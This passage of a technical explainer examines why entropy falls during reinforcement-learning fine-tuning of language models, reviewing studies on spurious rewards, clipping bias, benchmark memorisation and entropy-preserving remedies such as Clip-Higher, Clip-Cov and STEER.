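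A state with only two tokens shows why clipping favours the common one. Suppose the common token has a probability of 0.9 and the rare one 0.1. The rare token's limits are 0.12 and 0.08, while the common token's limits, 1.08 and 0.72, are too far away to matter. In logits, the rare token is 0.20 from its upper limit and 0.25 from its lower one, so random drift tends to reach the upper limit first. The pull back is also stronger at the upper limit. It is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the rare token's current probability, which gives 0.106 at the upper limit and 0.074 at the lower. Over many batches, the rare token loses probability to the common one.

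The bias shrinks as the two tokens' probabilities get closer, and disappears when both are 0.5. For probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35, the pull at the upper limit is 1.2 times the pull at the lower limit, compared with 1.4 times in the first case.

### Upper and lower clips move entropy in opposite directions

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) turns this argument into a theorem about entropy. With random rewards, the covariance formula gives zero change in entropy, because the advantages are unrelated to how probable an action is. The paper adds clipping to the calculation and proves that, under certain conditions, the upper clip lowers entropy and the lower clip raises it. In the two-token example, the upper clip stops the rare token from becoming more common, and the lower clip stops it from becoming rarer.

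The proof requires one token to hold nearly all the probability in a state, as is usual in language models. When Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on grade-school problems, one token had a probability of at least 0.9 in 78% of states at the start and in 92% after 360 steps. In a network with random weights, where every token is about equally likely, random rewards left entropy roughly constant.

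With the usual limit of 0.2 on both sides, the upper clip had the larger effect, so random rewards lowered entropy. In a more controlled test with Qwen2.5-3B and real rewards, Park and colleagues made one ordinary update, copied the model and optimizer state, and then changed only the clipping in the second update. The lower clip alone raised entropy by 0.0005 nats, and the upper clip alone reduced it by 0.0016. This is good evidence that the theorem holds for a real network and optimizer, a case its proof does not cover.

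Random rewards also lowered entropy in Llama and OLMo models, so clipping seems to concentrate policies in general, even though Shao and colleagues saw large accuracy gains mainly in Qwen models. Clipping is not the only cause of falling entropy. With correct rewards, entropy fell even when Park and colleagues removed the upper clip.

These experiments all used GRPO, which takes its clipping from PPO, so PPO should have the same bias. However, the closest PPO evidence on accuracy shows no gain from uninformative rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that flipped the rewards for some questions. Qwen2.5-7B still learned well with 40% of questions flipped, but it learned nothing at 50%, where the rewards carry no information on average. This general-purpose model's code habit hurt its accuracy, though, so amplifying the habit would not have raised accuracy anyway.

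### Training without clipping

If clipping causes the gains, they should disappear without it. Shao and colleagues disabled clipping in three ways: deleting it from the loss, enlarging each update to use the whole batch, and shrinking the batch to the size of one update. The last two work because clipping never takes effect when each batch gets only one update.

Accuracy and the share of code-style answers both rose with clipping, but none of the runs without clipping in the main comparison reproduced these increases within 650 steps. The average probability of the tokens in the model's answers also rose with clipping and stayed about the same without it.

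Repeated runs with different random seeds made the result less clear. With the two methods based on batch size, scores stayed stable and did not improve, but these methods also made only an eighth as many updates, which might have been too few for any change to build up. Removing clipping kept the number of updates the same but made training erratic, and some of those runs reached high accuracy by chance. On average, accuracy improved only with clipping.

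In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with settings based on those of Shao and colleagues, but got the opposite result for accuracy. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. (This is a different team from the Chen, Li and Zou who studied reasoning patterns.)

Both groups' findings on entropy agree with the theory. Chen and colleagues saw entropy fall steadily with clipping and rise without it. They explain the rise with a second-order calculation, in which random updates affect entropy even without clipping. For a choice between two actions, entropy falls on average when the more likely action has a probability below 0.824 and rises when the probability is higher. Random updates can flatten a very lopsided choice more easily than they can sharpen it further.

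Accuracy therefore improved in some runs as entropy fell and in others as it rose. Falling entropy cannot fully explain the gains, even if clipping reliably lowers entropy.

### How large is the clipping bias?

Chen and colleagues also argue that clipping has too little effect for the model to learn anything from it. In their runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and about 0.1% on average. From this rate and their other settings, they calculate that the unclipped part of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction that clipping makes.

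This comparison ignores the sign of each term. Under random rewards, the unclipped part changes direction from update to update and averages to zero, whereas a bias always pushes the same way. After $n$ updates, independent random pushes of size 17 add up to about $17\sqrt{n}$, while consistent pushes of size 1 add up to $n$. The bias would therefore catch up after $17^2$, or about 290, updates, which is only 36 batches in the setup of Shao and colleagues.

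The estimate favours the clipping explanation, because the real ratio may be far above 17 and the corrections are not all in the same direction. The calculation of this ratio is also idealised, since it treats the learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ as the step size of a tabular policy, although a network's optimizer rescales its updates. The bound shows that clipping is a small part of each update, but a small, consistent effect could still change the model's habits over hundreds of steps.

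The first version of *Spurious Rewards*, from June 2025, presented clipping as a hypothesis and left the exact mechanism to future work. Shao and colleagues offer clipping as the explanation in their revised abstract of February 2026, although Chen and colleagues had published their objections two months earlier.

### Did the model remember the test?

A different explanation is that the test problems were in the model's training data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. From that portion alone, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the right final answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, the Qwen model did not reproduce the rest of any problem.

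This is strong evidence that the pretraining data contained much of MATH-500, but it doesn't show that memorization caused the gains. To test that, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic problems that the model could not have seen, such as long expressions with fractions and powers. They trained the model on 700 of these with GRPO and tested it on 300 others. Correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and reversing the rewards quickly ruined performance.

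Unlike the MATH-500 problems, the new ones often have long decimal answers. Code may be less useful for these, since the model can't run the code it writes. A fairer comparison would use old and new problems of the same kind, and AIME, an American mathematics competition, comes closer to that. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems by 10.2 points. On the 2025 problems, written after the models' training data ended, the gains from faulty rewards mostly disappeared. Each year has only 30 questions, but the drop fits the memory account.

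Wu and colleagues also use the clipping asymmetry in their explanation. They argue that the tokens of a memorised answer already have a high probability, so clipping lets that probability grow. The model only has to learn the expected format before it produces the right answers. On new arithmetic problems, typical tokens have a probability nearer 0.5, so clipping favours none of them. Wu and colleagues therefore disagree with Shao and colleagues partly about whether clipping amplifies a style of reasoning or particular memorised answers.

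Wu and colleagues compared the wording of answers before and after training on random rewards. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was 0.60 for MATH-500 and about 0.25 for the new arithmetic problems. But the overlap on MATH-500 was 0.56 after training on correct rewards, so similar wording is not specific to random rewards.

The two explanations may also describe the same thing. Some of Qwen's answers to incomplete problems contained valid Python code, so the solutions it remembered may have been in code. Shao and colleagues found that the model still solved familiar problems when they changed the numbers, which it could not have done just by recalling the answers. It stopped using code when they retold a problem with a different story. Familiar wording may lead the model to use a method it has seen before, even when it has to work out a new answer.

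*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorisation inside the network and identifies layers that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recall. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A question that the model solved by switching to code would also meet this test, so the method cannot distinguish memorisation from a switch to code.

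### Do stronger models benefit more?

Chen and colleagues argue that neither memorisation nor anything special about Qwen can explain all the gains. They used random rewards to train R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that had learned from the answers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Without clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but training then became unstable and performance dropped sharply. The model also improved with clipping. QwQ-32B made early gains when trained on past AIME problems, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved little on them.

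These results are less decisive than they seem, partly because QwQ comes from the same developer as the other Qwen models. Chen and colleagues describe both the original Llama model and the teacher of the distilled version as contaminated on MATH-500, so the Llama result does not rule out memorization. It does show that random rewards can help a model from outside the Qwen family.

They propose that random rewards do less damage to a model that is usually right. Suppose 12 of 16 answers are correct. With correct rewards, each correct answer scores 0.25 above the group's average, for a total of 3. With random rewards, the expected total for those answers is 0. The damage is the difference between the two totals, which is 3 here. It is 4 when 8 answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are.

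The formula explains why training is steadier for strong models but not why they improve. The expected benefit to correct answers is zero however many there are, and the damage is smaller for a strong model only because even a perfect reward would have had less to add. The damage would be the same for a model with 2 correct answers out of 16 as for one with 14. To explain an improvement, Chen and colleagues have to add the effect of clipping on entropy. If a strong model already favours correct answers, concentrating its policy can make it right more often, but this doesn't explain the gains they saw without clipping.

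### What each account predicts for code

The three accounts make different predictions about the code share, even where they agree about accuracy.

| Account | Code share under random rewards | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping strengthens common habits | Rises where code is already the usual style, on old and new problems, but only with clipping | Rises if code is the better style |
| The model remembers test problems | Rises only if the remembered solutions contain code | Rises on leaked problems |
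| Strong models benefit | No particular prediction | Rises if the model is usually right already |

The rise in the code share from 65% to over 90% fits the clipping account best. The code share also did not rise in the main runs without clipping, although this is weaker evidence because results varied widely between seeds. Chen and colleagues' objections mainly concern accuracy, and their main experiments do not track how often the model writes code. Clipping could have caused the spread of code even if most of the gain in accuracy had another cause.

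But clipping acts on the choices within one answer, and the 65% is an average over 500 problems. If the model almost always wrote code on 65% of the problems and almost never on the others, clipping would strengthen both tendencies and leave the overall share at 65%. For the share to pass 90%, either the model must have sometimes written code and sometimes not on many problems, or the habit must have spread from some problems to others through the shared weights, as the robot's did between corridors and doorways. Sampling many answers to each problem before training would show which happened.

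Gupta and Joshi conclude that the question is still open, since the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. The evidence is also narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies in their review that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and using random rewards as a routine control. A more direct test would be to train a model on random rewards, with and without clipping, and measure how often it answers with code on problems written after its release. If that share rose only with clipping while accuracy stayed the same, clipping would be making an existing habit more common, and neither memory nor better reasoning could explain the rise.

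## Long training runs on reasoning models: stopping the fall in entropy

Entropy also falls when the reward is accurate. Cui and colleagues measured how closely a language model's accuracy follows that fall. They trained 11 base models from four families (Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math), with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems. They mainly used GRPO, with no entropy bonus or KL penalty.

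Over 2,400 updates, the average run had 73% of its entropy loss and 76% of its accuracy gain in the first 200. By update 800, a third of the way through training, the figures were 94% and 93%.

### An equation linking entropy to accuracy

Cui and colleagues found that one formula fitted all of these runs:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Here $R$ is accuracy on validation problems, $H$ is the average policy entropy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each model and dataset. Accuracy rises linearly as $e^H$, the effective number of tokens to choose from, falls towards one. At zero entropy, $e^H$ is 1 and accuracy is $b - a$, which the researchers interpret as a ceiling.

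For example, suppose $a$ is 30 percentage points and a model starts at 20% accuracy with an entropy of 0.6 nats. Then $b$ is 74.7 and the ceiling is 44.7%. Once entropy has fallen to 0.1 nats, accuracy is 41.5%, only 3.2 points below the ceiling.

A curve with only two constants fit more than 200 data points. On Qwen2.5-7B, the curve was the same for GRPO and two related algorithms, RLOO and PRIME, so the researchers think the constants depend on the model and the data. Within the Qwen2.5 family, both constants changed smoothly with model size, so runs on small models could help predict the results of larger ones.

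They also fitted the curve to the first 15% of training and used it to predict accuracy over the rest. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points for mathematics and 1.2 for programming. Most of the gain usually comes before that point, which makes these small errors less impressive. The curve also predicts accuracy only from a given entropy, not when entropy will fall.

### Does low entropy limit accuracy?

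The fit is a correlation, and two quantities that level off together can produce such a curve even if neither affects the other. If entropy and the remaining gap in accuracy both shrink by the same percentage at each update, plotting one against the other gives a straight line. Between 0 and 0.3 nats, $e^H$ departs from a straight line by less than 4% of its total rise, so the formula would fit almost perfectly. The "ceiling" would then be the level at which accuracy was going to flatten anyway.

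A better test is to change entropy deliberately. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with almost no clipping, which makes entropy hard to control. Entropy collapsed under plain GRPO and rose rapidly with an entropy bonus. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 44.9% with plain GRPO and 46.0% with the bonus, a small difference for such different entropy curves. Cui and colleagues likewise saw no relationship between accuracy and the level of entropy when they intervened to control it. One of their remedies kept entropy more than ten times as high as plain GRPO did and still produced better accuracy, which could not happen if the formula described a fixed exchange of entropy for accuracy.

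They acknowledge that the formula may not be universal, since studies with other models or with data from another policy have found different patterns. Chen and colleagues also ask whether entropy directly affects performance, since some methods improve models by minimising it.

Cui and colleagues suggest that a model can safely become more certain at first because its confidence is a good guide to whether it is right. But Jin and colleagues found that confidence matched accuracy less well in models with more severe entropy collapse. Greater certainty may therefore mostly strengthen correct answers early in training, while later it may strengthen whatever the model already prefers.

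The formula is useful for recognising a run that has stopped improving, but it doesn't show that raising entropy would restart improvement. That depends on whether the added randomness includes better ways of answering or only more mistakes.

### Why a plain entropy bonus often fails

The oldest remedy is the entropy bonus. Cui and colleagues tried four coefficients. Values of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, while 0.01, which Schulman and colleagues used for Atari, made entropy explode. A coefficient of 0.005 held entropy steady but gave no better accuracy than the other settings. A KL penalty towards the starting model also stabilised entropy but lowered accuracy.

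The size of a language model's vocabulary explains much of the difficulty with entropy bonuses. An Atari agent has at most 18 actions, whereas a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens or more, nearly all of them nonsense at any point in the text. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 99%. If the remaining 1% goes to a single sensible alternative, the entropy is 0.056 nats. If it is spread evenly over 100,000 unrelated tokens, the entropy is 0.171 nats, so the entropy bonus is about three times as large.

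A small chance of nonsense at each token adds up over a long answer. If the model picks a meaningless token 0.1% of the time, 63% of its 1,000-token answers will contain at least one.

Shen derived a bound on how far a policy trained with an entropy bonus can fall short of the best possible reward. When training has nearly converged, the bound is

$$\frac{\epsilon^2}{2\lambda C} + \lambda\,\big(N\log|A| - \log M\big)$$

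where $\lambda$ is the entropy coefficient, $\epsilon$ is the size of the remaining gradient, $C$ depends on how well the policy explores, $N$ is the maximum length of an answer, $|A|$ is the size of the vocabulary and $M$ is the number of best answers. The first term shows the benefit of a bonus, because the error shrinks with the square of the gradient. The second is the cost, which grows with length and vocabulary and shrinks when there are more good answers.

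With a coefficient of 0.002, the entropy bonus can total at most 0.58 over a game of 100 steps with 18 actions. For an answer of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000, it can reach 23.8, while a correct answer earns a reward of only 1. This bound is too large to guarantee anything, but that doesn't mean the bonus must fail.

Shen therefore tested the idea on an artificial task with 100,000 actions. A plain entropy bonus helped when 10 or 15 of the actions were optimal, but not when only 5 or 1 were.

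### Restricting the bonus and adjusting its size

Shen's remedy, AEnt, makes two changes to the bonus. One is to remove the least likely quarter or third of the vocabulary in each state, rescale the other probabilities to add up to 1, and calculate entropy from those alone, so the bonus doesn't reward making the removed tokens more likely. In the artificial task, this restricted bonus helped even when five or fewer actions were optimal.

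The second change adjusts the coefficient during training. If entropy $\tilde H$ over the restricted vocabulary falls below a lower limit, the coefficient increases by

$$\beta\,(\tilde H_{low} - \tilde H)$$

and if entropy rises above an upper limit, the coefficient decreases in the same way. For one model, the limits were 0.15 and 0.24 nats, the coefficient started at 0.002, and $\beta$ was also 0.002. If entropy drops to 0.05, each adjustment adds 0.0002, so the coefficient doubles after ten. Shen also set a maximum of 0.009, to stop a temporary fall in entropy from causing an overreaction.

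Shen compared plain GRPO, GRPO with an ordinary entropy bonus, and AEnt on two models with 1.5 billion parameters. Averaging the scores on six mathematics tests gives:

| Starting model | GRPO | Ordinary bonus | AEnt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 45.0% | 45.2% | 46.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 61.6% | 62.5% | 64.4% |

The ordinary bonus did help on the first model, matching plain GRPO's best score in 49 GPU-hours, compared with 57 for GRPO itself and 35 for AEnt. Around step 175, GRPO's entropy ran out and the ordinary bonus began to cause wild swings. Both methods' scores stopped rising at about the same time, while AEnt's kept improving.

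It is unclear why AEnt works. Removing a third of a 150,000-token vocabulary lowers the logarithm in Shen's bound only from 11.9 to 11.5, so the bound explains little of the gain. In a separate comparison, the adjustable coefficient kept answers shorter than a constant one did but didn't raise accuracy. With the constant coefficient, entropy rose sharply partway through training and the model repeated patterns of reasoning without solving more problems, which is a clear case of a bonus adding noise. Shen measured average accuracy over four attempts, not pass@k, so the results don't show whether AEnt preserved different ways of solving a problem.

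*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds a limited entropy term to the advantage, so tokens chosen where entropy is high get a larger advantage. It reports that entropy tends to be higher at words that connect steps of reasoning, such as "because" and "however", and when a model checks or corrects its work.

But a larger advantage raises the probability of the sampled token, not the alternatives. Hao and colleagues found that entropy changes most in states where it is already high, and that this method can therefore speed up a decline in entropy once it has begun. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the method still ended with slightly higher accuracy than plain GRPO, at 45.1% against 44.2%.

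### Letting rare tokens rise faster

PPO's upper clip holds back rare tokens more than common ones, as the experiments with random rewards showed. *DAPO* therefore raises the upper limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28, a change called Clip-Higher, and leaves the lower limit at 0.8. Loosening the lower limit as well would let training push the probabilities of rare tokens towards zero more quickly. Hao and colleagues confirmed that this makes the collapse worse.

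A token with a probability of 1% can now rise to 1.28% in one batch instead of 1.2%. This small difference compounds over many batches. If the model sampled the token in a successful answer in every batch, and its probability always rose by the maximum allowed, the token would reach 50% in 16 batches instead of 22.

The *DAPO* team trained Qwen2.5-32B and added its techniques one at a time. It measured accuracy on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, with 32 attempts at each:

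| Technique added | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| Ignoring answers that ran out of space | 36% |
| Clip-Higher | 38% |
| Gradually penalising overlong answers | 41% |
| Giving every token equal weight in the loss | 42% |
| Replacing groups with identical rewards | 50% |

Clip-Higher clearly raised entropy, but it increased accuracy by only 2 points. The largest gain came from replacing groups in which all the answers were right or all were wrong. Replacing them addresses a consequence of entropy collapse but doesn't increase entropy. The gain measured for each change may depend on the order in which the changes were added.

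Clip-Higher is better targeted than an entropy bonus. The upper clip affects only tokens with positive advantages, so raising it lets the probability of rare tokens in correct answers increase further. However, GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so an odd choice of words in a correct solution benefits as much as a rare token that leads to a better method.

*DAPO* also describes a harmful rise in entropy. The original GRPO loss gives each answer equal weight, so each token in a long answer counts for less. Training then does too little to discourage long answers full of gibberish and repetition, and entropy and length both increase. Giving every token equal weight reduced this problem. This change helped by limiting entropy, while Clip-Higher helped by raising it.

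### Sparing a few tokens

The covariance formula links falling entropy to updates that favour already probable actions. Cui and colleagues turned it into a score for each token in a batch:

$$\big(\log\pi(y_i) - \overline{\log\pi}\big)\big(A_i - \bar A\big)$$

where the bars denote averages over the batch. At the first training step for Qwen2.5-7B, the average score was 0.003, but the highest 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65. The researchers reasoned that restraining these few tokens might be enough to stop the collapse, and they tried two methods:

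- *Clip-Cov* picks tokens at random from those with scores between 1 and 5 and removes them from the update. It removes 0.02% of all tokens, or 200 in a batch of a million.
- *KL-Cov* takes the tokens with the highest scores and penalises any change from their probabilities at the time the model generated the batch. It applied to 0.2% of tokens for the 7B model and 0.02% for the 32B model.

A token can get a high score if it is common and appears in a correct answer, or if it is rare and appears in a wrong one, since the product of two negative numbers is positive. The second kind probably gets the highest scores, although Cui and colleagues emphasise the first. With eight answers per prompt, the largest possible advantage is 2.65. The logarithm of a probability cannot exceed zero, so a common token could reach a score of 5.65 only if the average entropy were above 2 nats. Qwen2.5-Math-7B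 started at about 0.25 nats in the GRPO run described earlier. A rare token has no such limit, because the logarithm of its probability can be a large negative number.

These methods therefore mostly protect rare tokens from being penalised for appearing in a wrong answer. In the three-action example, the worthless action O has the highest score, at 0.12, compared with 0.04 for S and −0.84 for G. Penalising O mainly helps S. If training ignored that penalty, the first update would lower S's logit by 0.012 and raise G's by 0.048, instead of raising both by 0.06, so G would start to gain on S immediately.

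The drawback is that the method preserves the useless alternative as well as the useful one. O would keep a probability of 0.293 after that step instead of 0.264, and the average reward would rise only to 0.407 instead of 0.421. In a real task, though, a good approach sometimes fails too, and a rare one could disappear after a few unlucky attempts. Preserving rare approaches gives the good ones more chances to succeed.

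Cui and colleagues tested the methods on seven sets of mathematics problems. The averages of the seven scores are:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.1% | 45.2% |
| GRPO with Clip-Higher | 39.8% | 46.5% |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 41.7% | 50.6% |
| GRPO with KL-Cov | 41.1% | 51.6% |

(The averages printed in the paper differ from these by up to 1.3 points and put KL-Cov ahead on both models. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to running the two methods in an open-source training library, prints the same averages as the paper.)

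The larger model gained the most, especially on hard problems. KL-Cov raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 21.8% to 36.8%. Clip-Higher did nearly as well on that test, at 35.6%, but it lowered accuracy on the easier MATH-500 from 84.2% to 77.2%, and training with it later became unstable. Cui and colleagues suggest that the 32B model had learned more useful alternatives in pretraining, which training could find once entropy stopped collapsing. The difference between the two models fits that explanation, because there is no obvious reason why added noise alone would help the larger model more. But the reported scores are averages or single attempts, so they don't show whether the model solved problems in more varied ways.

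### The same methods in another team's tests

Hao and colleagues compared these remedies with their own method, STEER, and averaged two training runs for each. Accuracy on six mathematics tests was:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 44.2% | 42.9% |
| Entropy bonus | 44.5% | not tested |
| Clip-Higher | 44.7% | not tested |
| KL-Cov | 44.4% | not tested |
| Clip-Cov | 45.7% | 41.2% |
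| OPO | 46.4% | 42.9% |
| STEER | 48.6% | 45.2% |

Clip-Cov raised the first model's score by 1.5 points and lowered the second's by 1.7. KL-Cov, the best method for the 32B model in Cui and colleagues' tests, made almost no difference. OPO changes how the algorithm calculates the advantage baseline and doesn't try to control entropy, but on the 7B model it beat every older entropy remedy Hao and colleagues tested. Each team's method won in that team's own experiments, so the size of these gains probably depends on how carefully the researchers tuned each method.

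Hao and colleagues also found that the covariance score correlates only weakly with the actual change in entropy during training. Its rank correlation was 0.04 to 0.08, where 1 would be perfect agreement, compared with 0.61 to 0.72 for their own estimate.

The difference comes from each method's reference point. Whether making a token more likely raises or lowers entropy depends on the entropy in that state. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.3. In a state with an entropy of 2 nats, the threshold is 0.14, so making the token more likely lowers entropy. In a state with an entropy of 0.7 nats, the threshold is 0.50, so the same change raises entropy. The covariance score uses the average over the whole batch, so it treats both cases alike.

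STEER estimates how much each token's update will change entropy, then reduces the weight of the tokens with the largest estimated changes in either direction. Even the most influential token keeps 70% of its weight. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, STEER had the highest pass@k with 256, 512 and 1,024 attempts. This is better evidence of useful variety than average accuracy would be, because a model that had only become more consistent would gain little from so many attempts.

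### Clipping by an entropy score, with a test on PPO

Wang and colleagues also take account of the entropy of the state in which a token occurs. They give each token a score of $p\,(\log p + H)$, where $p$ is the token's probability and $H$ is the state's entropy. This score is the rate at which raising the token's logit lowers entropy, as in the three-action example. They use it in two algorithms. The first, which we can call Clip-B, calculates the mean and standard deviation of the scores in a batch and removes tokens whose scores are too far from the mean. The second, Clip-V, first subtracts the expected score under the policy in that state, which is more precise but needs slightly more computation.

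They tested both mainly on tokens from wrong answers, because penalising a rare token there lowers entropy. In the three-action example, Clip-V's scores are 0.13 for S, −0.24 for G and −0.19 for O. If G failed through bad luck, it would be the first action Clip-V protected from a penalty.

The researchers trained two Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned models with GRPO and reported average accuracy and pass@k, with 32 attempts per AIME problem and 8 for each of 500 problems held out from the training data. The results for Clip-B were:

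| Model and test | Average, GRPO | Average, Clip-B | pass@k, GRPO | pass@k, Clip-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 16.9% | 19.7% | 50.0% | 56.7% |
| 7B, AIME 2025 | 15.4% | 16.4% | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| 7B, held-out problems | 48.0% | 49.7% | 76.8% | 80.2% |
| 14B, AIME 2024 | 22.5% | 23.3% | 66.3% | 66.7% |
| 14B, AIME 2025 | 17.6% | 20.6% | 50.0% | 56.7% |
| 14B, held-out problems | 53.0% | 60.4% | 84.0% | 85.6% |

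The held-out problems are the most informative, since a 6.7-point difference on the AIME is only two questions. With Clip-B, the 7B model solved 17 more of the 500 problems at least once, while its average accuracy rose by less than 2 points. The 14B model's average accuracy rose by 7.4 points but its pass@8 by only 1.6, so it mainly became more reliable on problems it could already solve.

Plain GRPO didn't reduce the range of problems the models could solve here. It raised the 7B model's pass@8 on the held-out problems from 70.2% to 76.8%. Clip-B added a further gain, but the experiment gives no evidence that it did so by restoring abilities GRPO had destroyed.

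Wang and colleagues also point out that GRPO left more problems than Clip-B on which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed. They interpret Clip-B's more mixed results as a sign of exploration. This evidence is ambiguous on its own, because a problem that the model used to solve every time and now solves half the time would also look like an improvement by this measure.

The gains were smaller on Qwen3-4B, InternLM3-8B and a distilled Llama model. Neither version changed any score on these models by more than 1.5 points, and some scores fell slightly. The researchers found that training on InternLM3 repeatedly broke down under plain GRPO but remained stable with their method.

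They also ran a small test with PPO on the 7B model, using the advantages from PPO's critic:

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 16.15% | 13.75% | 40.98% |
| PPO with Clip-B | 16.56% | 15.31% | 46.12% |
| PPO with Clip-V | 17.60% | 15.21% | 44.50% |

The PPO results matter because most of the other evidence on these remedies comes from GRPO, which calculates advantages differently. The best improvement on the 2024 AIME, from 16.15% to 17.60%, amounts to 14 more correct answers out of 960 attempts and could easily be chance. The gain on the held-out problems is more convincing, with about 200 more correct answers out of 4,000. But the researchers report only average accuracy for PPO, so it is unclear whether the remedies preserved useful alternatives or simply made training more stable.

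### Five versions of a search agent

These comparisons show methods after their developers have tuned them. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes what happened while developing a working method. The book covers experiments Verma ran on one or a few GPUs, including the search agent mentioned earlier.

The agent went through five versions. In the first, entropy collapsed. In the second and third, it exploded. The fourth used Clip-Higher, which was not enough by itself. The fifth used Clip-Cov, and entropy then swung up and down by smaller and smaller amounts.

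Cui and colleagues saw the same pattern of collapse and explosion when they tested the entropy bonus. A coefficient of 0.001 did little to stop the collapse, while 0.01 made entropy explode. A bonus with a fixed coefficient keeps pushing entropy up even when it is already high. Clip-Cov instead leaves some tokens out of an update, so it can slow a fall in entropy without directly rewarding randomness.

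Verma's experience is useful for diagnosis but is weaker evidence that Clip-Cov is the best remedy. Verma changed one agent repeatedly until it worked, and a different order of changes might have led to a different solution. A steadier entropy curve also does not show whether the agent searched in better ways. Showing that would require the agent to answer questions that earlier versions could not, or to find the same answers through different searches.

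## Which measurements reveal a dominant action

Policy entropy can be lower for a good policy than for a faulty one. Suppose a task has four equally common states and four actions. Each state has a different correct action, which earns a reward of 1. A *matching policy* always takes the correct action, so its policy entropy is zero. A *one-action policy* takes action 1 with probability 0.97 in every state and each other action with probability 0.01. Its policy entropy is 0.97 × 0.030 + 3 × 0.01 × 4.605 = 0.17 nats.

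Action shares show which policy has a dominant action. The matching policy uses each action 25% of the time, while the one-action policy uses action 1 for 97% of its moves. Entropy alone makes the matching policy look more collapsed, even though it earns an average reward of 1 and the one-action policy earns 0.25.

### Mutual information between state and action

Let $d(s)$ be the fraction of time that a policy spends in state $s$. The overall share of action $a$ is then

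$$\bar\pi(a) = \sum_s d(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)$$

These shares have an entropy of their own. Subtracting the policy entropy from it gives the *mutual information* between state and action:

$$I(S;A) = H(\bar\pi) - \sum_s d(s)\,H(\pi(\cdot\mid s))$$

Mutual information measures how much knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the action. For the matching policy it is 1.39 − 0 = 1.39 nats, the highest possible value with four actions. For the one-action policy it is 0.17 − 0.17 = 0.

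Both policies could come from the same clone. Suppose the cloned policy has a habit of taking action 1. In the state where action 1 is correct, it takes that action 70% of the time and the others 10% each. In the other three states, it takes the correct action 40% of the time, action 1 another 40%, and the remaining two 10% each. The measurements in nats, with the average reward, are:

| Policy | Policy entropy | Entropy of action shares | Mutual information | KL from clone | Average reward |
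|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned | 1.13 | 1.27 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.475 |
| Matching | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| One-action | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.25 |

Policy entropy falls steeply both when the chosen action comes to depend on the state and when one action dominates in every state. Mutual information between states and actions distinguishes the two cases because it rises in the first and drops to zero in the second.

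Low mutual information is harmless when one action is best in every state, and a policy with high mutual information can still perform terribly. For example, a policy that deterministically takes a different wrong action in each state has 1.39 nats of mutual information and receives no reward. The cars that stayed stopped in CARLA are a milder case. Their throttle depended strongly on their own speed, which is part of the state, when it should have depended on the traffic light.

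Mutual information is best calculated from the network's probabilities. If a log contains each state only once, with the action the policy took, every action appears fully determined by its state. An estimate from that log then equals the entropy of the action shares for any policy, including the one-action policy.

In language models, mutual information between tokens and their context is always high because grammar makes the next token depend heavily on the preceding text. A more useful measure is the mutual information between method and problem, which sorts whole answers by method and treats each problem as a state. In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' experiment with forward and backward reasoning, this would be zero for a model that chose its method at random and for one that always reasoned forwards. A model that learned to match the method to the problem would score 0.69 nats with equal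 numbers of both kinds of problem, and 0.33 nats if one kind made up 90%. With only eight sampled answers per problem, though, the random model would appear to score about 0.07, so small values are weak evidence that a model matches its method to the problem.

### Action shares in a Pokémon agent

Dominant actions can develop under PPO without any imitation. In *PokeRL*, Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) trained PPO agents from scratch on the opening of Pokémon Red. The agents had to leave the player's house, walk to a patch of tall grass and win a first battle. At first, 32.1% of their actions were presses of the A button, 28.4% were no-ops (no button pressed) and only 27.2% were movements.

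The researchers then subtracted 0.1 from the reward after three presses of the same button in a row, and another 0.2 after more than five. They added a tiny reward when the last several actions included at least four different ones. They also removed the Start and Select buttons, which open menus. Movements rose to 68.2% of actions, A and B together fell to 24.3%, and no-ops fell to 7.5%.

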